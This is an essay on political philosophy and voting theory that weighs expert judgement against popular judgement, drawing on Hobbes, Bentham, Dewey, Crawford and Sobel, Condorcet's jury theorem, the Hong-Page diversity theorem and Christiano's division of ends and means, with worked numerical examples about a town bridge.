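Thomas Hobbes, a philosopher who lived through the English Civil War, shared Cleon's suspicion and proposed a much more drastic remedy. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), he asks why bees and ants can live together without a government and people can't. He answers that each bee's private good is also the common good, whereas people enjoy comparing themselves with others. Many think they are wiser and better able to govern than the rest, and they pull the state in different directions until it falls into civil war. They also have an "art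 of words" that can make good look evil and evil look good. Hobbes is describing people who think they are wise, and they aren't always right about that. He would give all power to one man or one assembly, but then everyone depends on that ruler's aims, and Machiavelli had already called a prince who can do as he pleases a madman.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, is more helpful on how a ruler should take advice. His first condition is that a counsellor's ends and interests be consistent with those of the person he advises, an early statement of congruence. The counsellor also needs to reason clearly and to have long experience of the matter in question, and Hobbes doubts that anyone has enough experience of all the business of a state. He thinks that where there are reliable rules, as in the geometry of buildings, knowing the rule is worth more than any amount of experience.

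Hobbes distrusts advisers who urge instead of explaining, because he thinks vehemence is a sign that they are serving themselves. He would also hear them one at a time, since a ruler can interrupt an adviser in private and test his reasons. In an assembly, people with a private interest become passionate, and passion makes them eloquent enough to persuade the others. This is good advice for anyone able to ask the right questions, but a ruler who knows nothing about bridges will learn little by interrupting an engineer.

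Able people can mislead the public without being vain or ambitious. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought their positions led them to do it. He called an interest sinister when it sets a person or group against the community. *Utility and Democracy*, a history of his political thought, dates this idea to about 1804 and argues that it strongly influenced his understanding of politics. In an 1823 passage included in Liberty Fund's *Jeremy Bentham on how the interests of the many*, he describes lawyers' interest as hostile to that of everyone who goes to law or may need to. Lawyers earn more when the law is slow, expensive and obscure, and their skill helps them keep it that way.

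Bentham thought statesmen had similar incentives. Hart, Chartier and colleagues (2018) summarise part of his *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* of 1817, in which he attacked the salaries of placemen, pensioners and other hangers-on of the state. He thought these salaries corrupted the ruling few at everybody else's expense. But he still wanted able officials. In the essays he published in 1830 as *Official Aptitude Maximized, Expense Minimized*, he looked for ways to make government both competent and cheap, and treated official corruption as the central problem. His general solution was to arrange officials' duties, pay and exposure to the public so that they could do well for themselves only by doing their jobs well. His suspicion is easier to test than Cleon's, since one can find out how a lawyer earns his fees but not whether a speaker is vain.

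John Dewey made a less accusing version of the argument in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He warned that experts inevitably become so removed from common interests that they form "a class with private interests and private knowledge", and added that in social matters private knowledge is not knowledge at all. This can happen without bribery, because people who live and work apart from the public gradually lose touch with what it needs. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since an engineer who crosses the river with everybody else may stay in touch. But Dewey adds to Bentham's account the idea that isolation can damage what experts know about a community as well as what they want for it.

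### Ability and congruence in numbers

These writers all worry that ability becomes dangerous in a person with the wrong aim. A simple formula shows when it does. Suppose a judge has to choose between two options, one of which is better for the community. With probability g, the judge's own aim favours that option, and the judge then picks it with probability c. With probability 1 − g, the judge's aim favours the other option, and the judge picks the right one only by mistake, with probability 1 − c. If ability is the same in both situations, the probability of the right choice is:

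accuracy = gc + (1 − g)(1 − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer has an ability of 0.95 and a congruence of 0.7. Her accuracy is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. A shopkeeper with an ability of 0.7 and a congruence of 0.95 has the same accuracy, because ability and congruence play the same role in the formula, so the town has no reason to prefer either of them.

Suppose an adviser's aims match the town's only 40% of the time. With an ability of 0.7, his accuracy is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. If his ability rises to 0.95, his accuracy falls to 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41, because he has become better at getting what he wants, which is usually not what the town needs.

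Raising c by some amount changes accuracy by 2g − 1 times that amount, so more ability helps when g is above one half, does nothing when g is one half, and hurts when g is lower. Cleverness itself would be harmful only if clever people's aims conflicted with the public's more often than not. This may be true of a bribed speaker on the issue he was bribed about, but it is hard to believe about clever people on public questions in general.

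The weaker claim that ordinary people judge better on balance would be enough for Cleon. Even that claim requires a large difference in aims if the difference in ability is large. In the first example, the shopkeeper's aims conflict with the town's in 5% of decisions, and the town would do better to trust him only if the engineer's aims conflicted with its own in more than 30%. If the engineer's ability were only 0.75, that threshold would fall to 14%.

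The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it overrates an engineer whose interests conflict with the town's mainly on the most expensive projects. It also leaves out the number of options. When there are many, a badly motivated judge who makes a mistake will seldom pick the best one by accident, so incompetence offers less protection. Dewey would object to treating ability and congruence as separate, since isolation may lower both.

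The formula also describes somebody who makes the decision, whereas an adviser only recommends one. If everybody knew that an adviser had an ability of 0.95 and a congruence of 0.4, the town could do the opposite of whatever he recommended and be right 59% of the time. But he would soon notice this and start recommending the option he did not want.

### What an interested expert can tell the public

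In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the outcome of this kind of guessing. In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not. The expert sends a message, with no direct penalty for anything it says, and the decision-maker acts on it without being able to check it. The two want similar but not identical things, and both know how much their aims differ.

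Suppose the best budget for the town's bridge is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10 million. The engineer knows the figure, but he always wants to spend £1 million more than is best for the town. If the town believed whatever figure he gave, he would add £1 million to the true one. The town would expect this and subtract £1 million, so he would add £2 million, and so on. In the end, the town would learn nothing from his exact figures.

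The adviser can still be believed if his report is vaguer. Suppose he says only whether the best budget is below or above £3 million, and the town then spends the midpoint of the range he names, either £1.5 million or £6.5 million. If the best budget is £2 million, he wants £3 million, which is closer to the lower budget, so he has no reason to lie. If it is £4 million, he wants £5 million and truthfully says "above". The dividing line has to be £3 million because, when that is the best budget, he wants £4 million, which is equally far from both budgets the town might choose. In this example, he cannot credibly say anything more precise.

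Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that an expert, however much he knows, can only tell the decision-maker which of a few ranges the answer lies in. These ranges tend to get wider as their interests diverge. If the engineer wanted to spend £2.5 million more than was best for the town, the town would have no reason to believe anything he told it.

Nobody in the model is misled. The town knows the engineer's bias and interprets his report correctly, but it never learns most of what he knows. The engineer would also be better off if he could commit to telling the truth. Without advice, the town's typical budgeting error (the square root of the average squared error) is about £2.9 million. With his advice, it is about £1.8 million. If the engineer set the budget, he would always overspend by exactly £1 million, so the town would do better to put this slightly biased expert in charge than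 to ask for his advice. If his bias were £4 million, the town would do better to ignore him.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the public knows how biased the expert is. Diodotus had a harder case in mind, in which the public cannot tell which advisers are honest. Suppose the town has learned to subtract £1 million from every engineer's figure. An honest engineer who thinks the right budget is £4 million now has to say £5 million to get it, so, as Diodotus said, she must lie to be believed.

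The town in the model also has fewer defences than a real town would. A real town could ask to see the calculations, pay a second engineer to look for mistakes in them, or compare the engineer's past estimates with what his bridges cost. Hobbes's cross-examination would help for the same reason. But the loss in the model does not depend on unusual ambition. It occurs whenever an adviser, whether an engineer, a ministry or an AI system, knows more than the public and wants something slightly different.

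### When voters, politicians or judges should decide

If advice loses so much information, a community might prefer to let an official decide. It then has to choose whether voters should be able to remove that official. *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, compares a direct vote with decisions by an elected politician and by a "judge", their word for any official whom voters cannot dismiss. In the paper's model, the public initially thinks one of two options is more likely to be right. Officials know which one is right, but some of them want the opposite of what is good for the public.

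For example, suppose the popular option is right 60% of the time, and an official shares the public's aim 70% of the time. There are two decisions with an election between them, and voters do not find out in time whether the first decision was right. These numbers are again only for illustration. They give the following probabilities of a right decision:

| Who decides | First decision | Second decision |
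|---|---|---|
| The public, by direct vote | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A judge | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A politician who acts on his own view | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| A politician who panders to win re-election | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Since officials know the answer, a judge's ability is 1 and his accuracy equals his congruence. A politician who acts on his own view is equally accurate before the election. Officials who share the public's aim choose the popular option more often than those who don't, so voters can then improve their chances by re-electing officials who chose it and replacing the rest. But a politician who cares above all about keeping his job will choose the popular option whatever he knows, so his choice only repeats the voters' own guess and they learn nothing about him from it.

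With these numbers, the politician is the best choice if he acts on his own view, and otherwise the judge is. If the popular option were right 80% of the time, a direct vote would be better than any of the officials. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are most useful when the public knows little about the question, finding out more is expensive, and the results take a long time to appear, as is often true of technical decisions. Elections work better when they remove officials with bad aims without frightening the good ones into pandering. Accountability can also hurt minorities, because a politician who needs a majority may give too little weight to everyone else.

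By this reasoning, the strength of the bridge's piers is a good question for a judge. However, the judge's congruence is fixed in the model, and Bentham would have asked how the job affects it. Contractors have good reason to befriend an official whom nobody can dismiss. If their friendship reduced his congruence from 0.7 to 0.55, the town would do better to vote on the piers, even though voters know much less about them.

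### Would ordinary people's aims be any better?

One reply to Cleon is that ordinary voters also pursue narrow interests. Mill feared that a working-class majority would pass laws for its own benefit, and the Athenians had something to gain at Mytilene. After the revolt, they divided all of Lesbos except the land of Methymna into 3,000 allotments. They reserved 300 for the gods and gave the rest by lot to Athenian citizens, and the Lesbians who farmed the land had to pay a rent of two minae a year for each allotment. Thucydides doesn't say that anyone had this in mind during the debate, but the citizens Cleon praised as fair judges were judging people whose property their city could take.

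A voter with a narrow aim can still be highly congruent. Because the shopkeeper's stake in the bridge is average, even a selfish vote will usually be for what is good for the town. Selfish voting does more harm when the costs fall on a few people. If a plan gives 60 residents £10 each and costs the other 40 £50 each, selfish voters pass it by 60 to 40 and leave the town £1,400 worse off. A selfish engineer could hardly do more harm, and the town could dismiss her. Whether clever people are more selfish than others is an empirical question, and none of the writers from Cleon to Dewey measured it.

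In *The Power of the Multitude*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg defends democracy without claiming that ordinary people have especially good judgement or pure aims. He values elections and universal suffrage for the protection they give against state capture, in which a faction uses state power for its own ends at the expense of other groups. He accepts that most voters know little about policy. He thinks that most, but not all, try to vote for the common good, and that their ideas of it are biased.

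Bagg first considers a proposal by the philosopher Daniel A. Bell to select a country's top leaders on merit instead of electing them. Political merit is a vague standard, and the people already in power would apply it. They could gradually fill every level of government with allies and call each appointment deserved. Elected leaders try similar things, but they know they may lose the next election and face retaliation from their successors. Organised opposition parties also resist them, as do lawyers, journalists and officials committed to the rules. Bell relies mainly on the moral education of leaders to prevent such abuse, but Bagg does not expect that to work for ever.

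Bagg contrasts this with science, where selection by merit works fairly well. In an established field, scientists largely agree on what good work is, and few of their findings affect who has power, so outsiders seldom try to take control of the process. In politics, the people who would choose a country's leaders on merit disagree about what government is for, and they all have much to gain from controlling the choice.

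Jason Brennan's voter examination has a similar problem, since whoever sets it can choose who votes. Brennan guesses that US Democrats would want either a very low or a very high educational requirement, while Republicans would want something in between, such as a high-school diploma. Bagg replies that either party could use a brief majority to impose the requirement that suited it, win the next election more easily, and then adjust the requirement again. This would be more powerful than drawing electoral districts to one party's advantage, because it would change who can vote, not just where their votes count. Parties would also spend heavily on coaching their supporters to pass, which would make the parties more dependent on rich donors.

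Bagg expects little benefit in return. Voters choose between parties rather than policies, largely out of loyalty to groups. Poorly informed people can still protect their interests by following leaders they trust, although he admits that those leaders can exploit them. An examination would therefore mostly exclude people whose groups already have little power.

Bagg thinks that giving the state less power, so that capturing it is worth less, sometimes helps and sometimes makes capture easier. During the Lochner era, from 1897 to 1937, the US Supreme Court repeatedly struck down redistributive laws that had wide majority support. Some of the justices believed they were defending the general interest in economic growth against organised labour. Bagg thinks they were really defending industrialists against nearly everyone else. If he is right, able and probably sincere men whom voters could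 not remove mistook the interest of one class for the interest of all.

In terms of the formula, Bagg mostly gives up on raising voters' ability and tries to keep rulers' congruence from falling. Anyone who could choose their own voters or successors would be tempted to misuse that power, so his argument does not require clever people to be more ambitious than others. It counts against giving able people permanent control, but not against listening to them. Its weakest point is the evidence, because Bagg argues from incentives and selected cases and does not count how often each kind of government has been captured. He also grants that a government selected on merit might sometimes do better than an elected one.

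Bagg also acknowledges that democracies have done terrible things, especially to people who are not their citizens. Elections give voters some protection against their rulers, but the people of Mytilene had no vote in the assembly that decided whether to kill them.

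## Can many ordinary judges outdo a few able ones?

Bagg defends elections without claiming that ordinary people judge well. In Book III, chapter 11 of his *Politics*, Aristotle suggests that the many, though individually unremarkable, may together judge better than the few best, just as a feast to which many people contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for. He says that each has some share of virtue and good sense, and that together they are like one man with many feet, hands and senses. He thinks this makes the many better judges of music and poetry, because some understand one part and some another.

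He doubted that the claim holds for every multitude, since the same argument would then apply to animals, and he thought some people differed little from them. He also wanted ordinary citizens to elect officials and hold them to account together, but not to hold high office individually.

Pooling what people know improves a group's judgment only if its members know different things. In the town that wants a bridge, a boatman may know where the current eats into the bank, a teacher when the children cross, and a nurse which roads the ambulances use, while the engineer may know none of this. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a different reason to trust the many, which applies even if all voters are equally able and only slightly better than chance.

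### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that voters are independent, so knowing that one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concludes that the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that the probability approaches 1.

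Three residents who are each right with probability 0.6 do better by majority vote than alone. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. Each vote is like a toss of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, so the more people vote, the more likely the majority is to be right.

The theorem allows a large crowd of barely competent voters to beat a small panel of good experts:

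| Who votes | Each is right with probability | Majority is right with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1,001 voters | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 10,001 voters | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 10,001 voters | 0.49 | 0.02 |

If each of the 1,001 voters has a 0.51 chance of being right, about 510 will be right on average. That is only about ten more than a majority needs, and chance typically moves the count by about 16 votes. With 10,001 voters, the average is 100 votes more than a majority needs, and chance typically moves the count by only 50. The crowd becomes more accurate than the five experts at about 6,200 voters.

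By the same arithmetic, if voters are slightly worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. When p falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a crowd of 10,001 goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that without particular evidence of voters' competence, the theorem is very unlikely to apply.

The voters don't all need to be equally able. In an electorate of 10,001, suppose 200 people know the answer and the other 9,801 guess at random. The guesses roughly cancel out, and the majority is again right about 98% of the time. Nobody has to identify the 200, which is an advantage over any scheme that gives them extra votes. But if each of the guessers is right with probability 0.49 instead of 0.50, the majority is right only about half the time. Brennan's evidence that some voters hold systematically false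 beliefs is therefore more damaging to this argument than his evidence that most know very little.

For a given average ability, a jury can do better when its members' abilities are unequal. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that identifies the best possible jury for any average. Three jurors who are each right with probability 0.7 reach the right verdict 78% of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.7, but the jury is always right because the first two form a majority.

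On questions of collective interest, a vote is right only if it is for what is good for the community, so p depends on congruence as well as ability. Suppose every voter has an ability of 0.6. The earlier formula then gives a p of 0.51 if congruence is 0.55, and 0.49 if it is 0.45. If congruence falls from 0.55 to 0.45, a crowd of 10,001 goes from being right 98% of the time to 2%, even though its members are just as able as before and it still reliably picks what most of them want.

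### When everyone makes the same mistake

The assumption that real voters are most likely to violate is independence. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another's votes, but they may still make the same mistakes because they read the same newspaper, learned the same way of thinking about the problem, or asked the same AI model. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds that people influence each other before they vote, and that real electorates rarely satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions.

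Suppose that one time in ten, a faulty survey of the river bed reaches all 10,001 voters and lowers each one's probability of being right from 0.51 to 0.49. Each voter is still right 50.8% of the time overall, only slightly less than before. But the majority is right 98% of the time without the faulty survey and almost never with it, which makes 88% overall. A larger crowd could get closer to 90% but never exceed it. If the voters made just as many mistakes independently, a large enough crowd would almost always be right.

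One can try to save the theorem by requiring only that voters be independent given the evidence they share. This assumption is much more plausible, but the theorem then also requires voters to do better than chance whatever that evidence is, including when the survey is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this tension as fundamental and recommends a version of the theorem that assumes only that voters' competence is more often high than low. In that version, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but even an infinitely large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

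A small amount of copying can do even more damage. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. The leader is no more competent than anyone else, according to *Bridging Dependence* (2026). Suppose that each of 10,001 voters has a 5% chance of copying the leader and is otherwise right with probability 0.51. Each voter's probability of being right rises to about 0.53 if the leader is right and falls to about 0.48 if the leader is wrong, so the majority is almost certain to side with the leader. The crowd is therefore right 51% of the time, the same as its leader.

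Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann later extended the model to leaders who are more or less competent than their followers. If the leader were an engineer who is right 90% of the time, the crowd would also be right 90% of the time, compared with 98% if everyone ignored her. This is true even though listening to her would make each voter slightly more accurate. More competent voters can copy the leader more often. Voters who are right 60% of the time could each copy her one time in six before a mistake of hers made them individually more likely to be wrong than right.

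When residents discuss what they know, they become better informed, but they also come to rely on the same sources, so their remaining mistakes are more alike.

Experts who trained together have the same problem. If the five experts all learned a method that misleads all of them one time in ten, their majority is right about 85% of the time instead of 94%, slightly worse than the crowd with the faulty survey. If they always agreed because of their training, five would be no better than one, at 80%. A town that wants a second opinion on its bridge should therefore look for an engineer from a different school, even a slightly less able one. Whether experts or voters share more of their mistakes is an empirical question, and we can't infer the answer from the size of the crowd.

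### How much should an able judge's vote count?

Giving judges equal votes can make a group less accurate than its ablest member. If a judge who is right with probability 0.9 decides by majority with two others who are each right with probability 0.6, the probability of a right decision falls from 0.90 to 0.79. The two weaker judges sometimes correct her, but more often they outvote her when she is right.

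The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to weight the votes in 1982. If the judges are independent and the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, each vote should have the weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. When the judge at 0.9 says that the town should build, the odds that she is right are 9 to 1. When a judge at 0.6 says that it shouldn't, the odds that he is right are only 1.5 to 1. The odds from independent judges multiply, so five opponents at 0.6 produce odds of about 7.6 to 1, which is too low to overrule her, but six produce about 11.4 to 1, which is enough. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so we can add the weights, and her vote counts for about 5.4 of theirs. A judge who is no better than a coin toss gets no weight, and one who is worse gets a negative weight, because the opposite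 of what he says is more likely to be right.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* argues that the majority in a very large electorate will almost certainly be right if votes are given weights sufficiently correlated with competence, even if competence is measured imperfectly. This looks like a mathematical argument for Mill's plural voting.

But weighting votes by ability requires someone to measure it. Suppose that five judges are each right 60% of the time, but an examiner gives one of them the weight suited to a judge who is right 90% of the time. She can then outvote the other four, so the group is right 60% of the time, compared with 68% if the votes were equal. If the examiner instead thinks her accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, he should treat it as 75%, which makes her vote worth about 2.7 of the others. Uncertainty about ability is therefore a reason to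 make votes more equal, but not necessarily completely equal.

The examiner also has to measure how often people pick what is good for the public, which depends on their congruence as well as their ability. The engineer in the earlier example had an ability of 0.95 but a congruence of only 0.7, so she picked what was good for the town 68% of the time. A test of her ability would make her vote worth about 7.3 votes from people who are right 60% of the time, when it should be worth about 1.9. The weights would also be wrong if highly able people tended to share the same interest, since the formula treats every judge as independent. Epistocrats can use this result only if they can measure abilities reasonably well and the people with the extra votes share the public's aims. This second condition was the fourth premise of Plato's argument, and Estlund's doubts about hidden biases apply to it.

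### Diverse problem solvers

The jury theorem assumes that someone has already supplied two options. In practice, the town first has to come up with a good design, and for that Aristotle's feast is a better model than a vote. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known attempt to make this idea exact. They claimed to show that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones, or in their words, that "diversity trumps ability".

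They used a computer simulation in which simple programs search for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each program has three step lengths, say 4, 12 and 5. It checks the number 4 places ahead and moves there if that number is higher, then tries 12 places, then 5, then 4 again, until none of its steps leads to a higher number. In a group, the programs take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped.

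In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine and random numbers between 1 and 100. The random groups averaged 94.8 and the groups of the best programs averaged 92.5. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best programs tended to get stuck in the same places because they resembled one another. In one run, all nine used the steps 4 and 12.

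Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem to explain the result. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example of how it works. One can picture three planners who improve on four bridge designs, A to D, of which D is the best. The table shows what each planner turns a design into:

| Starting design | Value | First planner | Second planner | Third planner |
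|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

If all four starting designs are equally likely, the first planner does best alone, with an average result of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But she can't improve on B. The second planner can turn B into C, and the first can then turn C into D, so the planners together always find the best design. A team of copies of the first planner would still get stuck at B.

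### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's conclusion adds little to its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes fails, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that many copies of the best solver do no better than one. It follows immediately that all the solvers together do better than a group of copies of the best one.

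This is hard to see in the formal statement, which describes solvers as drawn at random. Thompson explains the procedure with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws make up the "random" group, which will almost certainly include every solver at least once. Ten thousand throws will produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best" fifty are all copies of that one solver. The random group wins because it contains everyone, including the best. Page had applied the theorem to choosing two hundred employees from thousands of applicants, but an employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, and ten copies of a good worker would divide up the work instead of repeating it.

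Thompson also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. If two designs are equally good, one planner may swap the first for the second without getting any closer to the best, and the group can then get stuck. The proof works if we assume that no two options have the same value. Page replied that her counterexample violated a condition in his book, that some solvers can always find something better. Romaniega, who quotes the reply, answers that this is not the condition stated in the book.

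Other defenders thought Thompson had missed the point. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and says she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. A simple theorem can still be useful, since it may draw attention to something people overlook. But Page had called the claim as true as 1 + 1 = 2, and a reader would take that as a claim about hiring people, which the theorem doesn't support.

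The simulation is harder to dismiss, since nothing guarantees that its random groups will succeed. Thompson reproduced it and accepted that the random groups won, but she credited randomness rather than diversity. When she put together groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. However, that measure counts a program with the steps 1, 2, 3 and one with the steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, because no number is in the same position, although both check the same distances. A group can therefore score highly without searching in many different ways. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it.

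The simulation is weaker evidence about expertise than its slogan implies. A real expert should be able to solve more than one problem in their field, but Grim and colleagues point out that the "best" programs are best only on one set of random numbers. The same steps would probably do badly on another set, so their success reflects luck rather than skill.

They therefore made the landscape smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values. A program that did well on one landscape then tended to do well on others, which is closer to real expertise, and the groups of the best programs won. But when the researchers allowed a wider range of step lengths, random groups won again. Replacing turn-taking with a tournament, in which all members search at once, favoured groups that mixed the best programs with random ones. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, the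 published version of the paper, they warn against reading such results too broadly.

### From problem solvers to citizens

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's result to argue for democracy. She thinks democratic decisions tend to be good because they combine deliberation open to everyone with majority rule. Deliberation works better when people think about a problem in different ways. Since nobody can predict which problems a country will face or which ways of thinking it will need, the simplest way to ensure it has the right ones is to include everyone. Holman, Berger and colleagues observe in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018) that people have typically taken the Hong-Page model to support democracy over epistocracy.

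Romaniega thinks the theorem does not help Landemore, who has described it as showing that a random group can do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". The theorem assumes that a hundred Einsteins can do no more than one, and its random group usually includes an Einstein too.

The theorem also assumes that no solver makes a design worse. Landemore has argued against Brennan that one more uninformed voice can at most delay a good deliberation, because the others will filter out bad suggestions. This may be true of a small meeting with a good chair, but the theorem provides no evidence for it because it leaves out bad suggestions.

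To show how much depends on such choices, Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which solvers can block each other's suggestions. It compares an abler, somewhat less diverse group whose members never make anything worse with a fully diverse group that is slightly less able. The abler group now does better. Romaniega doesn't claim that this theorem describes society either, but he thinks that if one did argue about politics from such models, they would support including everyone above some threshold of ability, which is a form of epistocracy.

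Landemore also uses what Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Under this theorem, the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. She infers that an increase in diversity reduces the group's error by as much as an equal increase in ability does. But changing the diversity of guesses usually changes their accuracy too. If a bridge will cost £10 million and two residents guess £8 million and £12 million, their average is right. If the second resident guesses £16 million instead, the guesses are more diverse, but the average is £2 million too high.

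Landemore's point about uncertainty, which resembles one of Vandamme's objections to an examined council, doesn't depend on either theorem. It is a good reason to ask everyone for information and proposals, since the town can ignore the useless ones, but a weaker reason to give everyone an equal vote on the result, because a majority that doesn't understand the engineer's proposal can reject it.

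Hong and Page's work does show that one can't assume the best team consists of the best individuals. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares that assumption to choosing a relay team, where a coach should pick the fastest runners. A relay team needs the same ability from every runner, whereas designing a bridge needs several different abilities. Romaniega's example illustrates this, because the other two planners together outperform the first, although he says they can't. They never turn a worse design into D, but together they can turn A or B into C, so their average result is 0.81, compared with her 0.75.

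All these planners still agree that D is the best design. The Hong-Page theorem assumes that solvers share the same aim and rank the options in the same way, so they differ only in method. But a family on the river bank and a contractor may rank the four designs in opposite orders, and then each will think the other's improvement makes the design worse. However many search methods they have, they can't take turns until they reach the best design, because they disagree about which one it is.

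## Should citizens choose the ends and experts the means?

No engineer can tell the family on the river bank and the contractor whose ranking of the four designs is right. But the family and the contractor each know how a particular bridge would affect their own lives, and the engineer doesn't. Many defenders of democracy conclude from this kind of knowledge that citizens should choose the aims of policy and experts should work out how to achieve them.

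### What the wearer of the shoe knows

Aristotle, in *Politics*, uses this knowledge to answer an objection to letting ordinary people elect officials and hold them to account. The objection is that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient well, and that people who can steer are the best at choosing a pilot. He answers partly that people judge better together, as in his example of the feast. He adds that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

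Aristotle says a pilot judges a rudder better than its maker does, because the pilot uses it. This is an odd choice, since the pilot is himself an expert, and Plato's favourite example of one. Experts can be users too, as when an engineer drives across a bridge. Aristotle's examples therefore favour users over makers, which is different from favouring ordinary people over clever ones.

Dewey argued that the wearer knows best that a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted the public's competence. Dewey thought the best thing about voting was that it forces people to consult one another first, which brings their troubles to light. He wanted experts to discover and publish the facts, and citizens to judge what those facts meant for their common concerns.

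The wearer knows the effects on herself, but often not their causes. A tenant may know that she has had headaches all winter without knowing that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. Her knowledge also leaves out effects on other people. A driver who saves ten minutes on a new bridge doesn't hear the traffic from the bedrooms beside it. And the knowledge usually comes late, because nobody can experience the effects of a bridge that hasn't been built. Aristotle's argument therefore better supports letting citizens hold officials to account than letting them choose a design.

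### The ploughman and the professor

A bolder claim is that ordinary people are also good judges of right and wrong. Thomas Jefferson made it in *To Peter Carr*, an August 1787 letter advising his nephew on what to study. He thought conscience is as much a part of a person as a leg or an arm, that exercise strengthens it, and that it needs very little help from reason. If you put a moral case to a ploughman and a professor, he wrote, the ploughman will decide it "as well, & often better", because artificial rules have not led him astray.

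Jefferson's own life is awkward evidence for this. He enslaved hundreds of people, so his conscience evidently failed him where his interests were at stake. But he was also one of the most learned men in America, and a defender of the ploughman could blame his learning. Another difficulty is that the ploughman hears a case that somebody else has already stated. In politics, working out the facts is often most of the job, and someone with an excellent conscience can still approve a cruel policy because he doesn't know what it will do.

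Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that plain people were also harder to fool. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he imagines peasants settling the affairs of their state under an oak tree and always acting wisely. He says they do so because the common good is obvious to anyone with good sense, and because plain people are "hard to deceive because of their simplicity".

Rousseau says the peasants judge well as long as they regard themselves as a single body. Once particular interests start to matter, voters ask whether a proposal is good for some person or faction rather than for the state. They may be as simple as before, but their congruence has fallen. Rousseau also knew that a clever rascal might get the people of Paris or London to believe absurdities, and he blamed this on how those states were constituted. His argument is good for a village whose members live in much the same way, but weaker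 for a town where some families will lose their houses and others will get a shorter drive to work.

He also anticipated the division between ends and means. In a republic that uses both election and lot, he would elect people to posts that need special talent, such as military commands. He would fill judicial offices by lot, because they need only good sense, justice and integrity, which all citizens of a well-constituted state have.

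### Citizens in the driver's seat

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano works out this division for modern democracies. On his account, citizens choose society's basic aims, including the things people value for their own sake, the trade-offs between them, and limits on what the state may do to achieve them. They choose by electing parties that offer different packages of aims. Legislators bargain over the packages, and then politicians, officials and experts find the means. Christiano thinks citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as those who find the means faithfully pursue the chosen aims.

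Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) compares two responses to voters' ignorance. The legal scholar Ilya Somin wants governments to control less, so that voters need to know less. Christiano would keep the government's powers as they are and limit what voters decide.

Christiano gives several reasons for dividing the work this way. People learn about values and their own interests through everyday life, whereas economics takes years of full-time study. The choice of aims is also more likely than a scientific theory to favour one group over another, so people have more reason to want a vote on it. None of this assumes that experts are cleverer, and Christiano points out that an economist is an ordinary citizen when the subject is physics.

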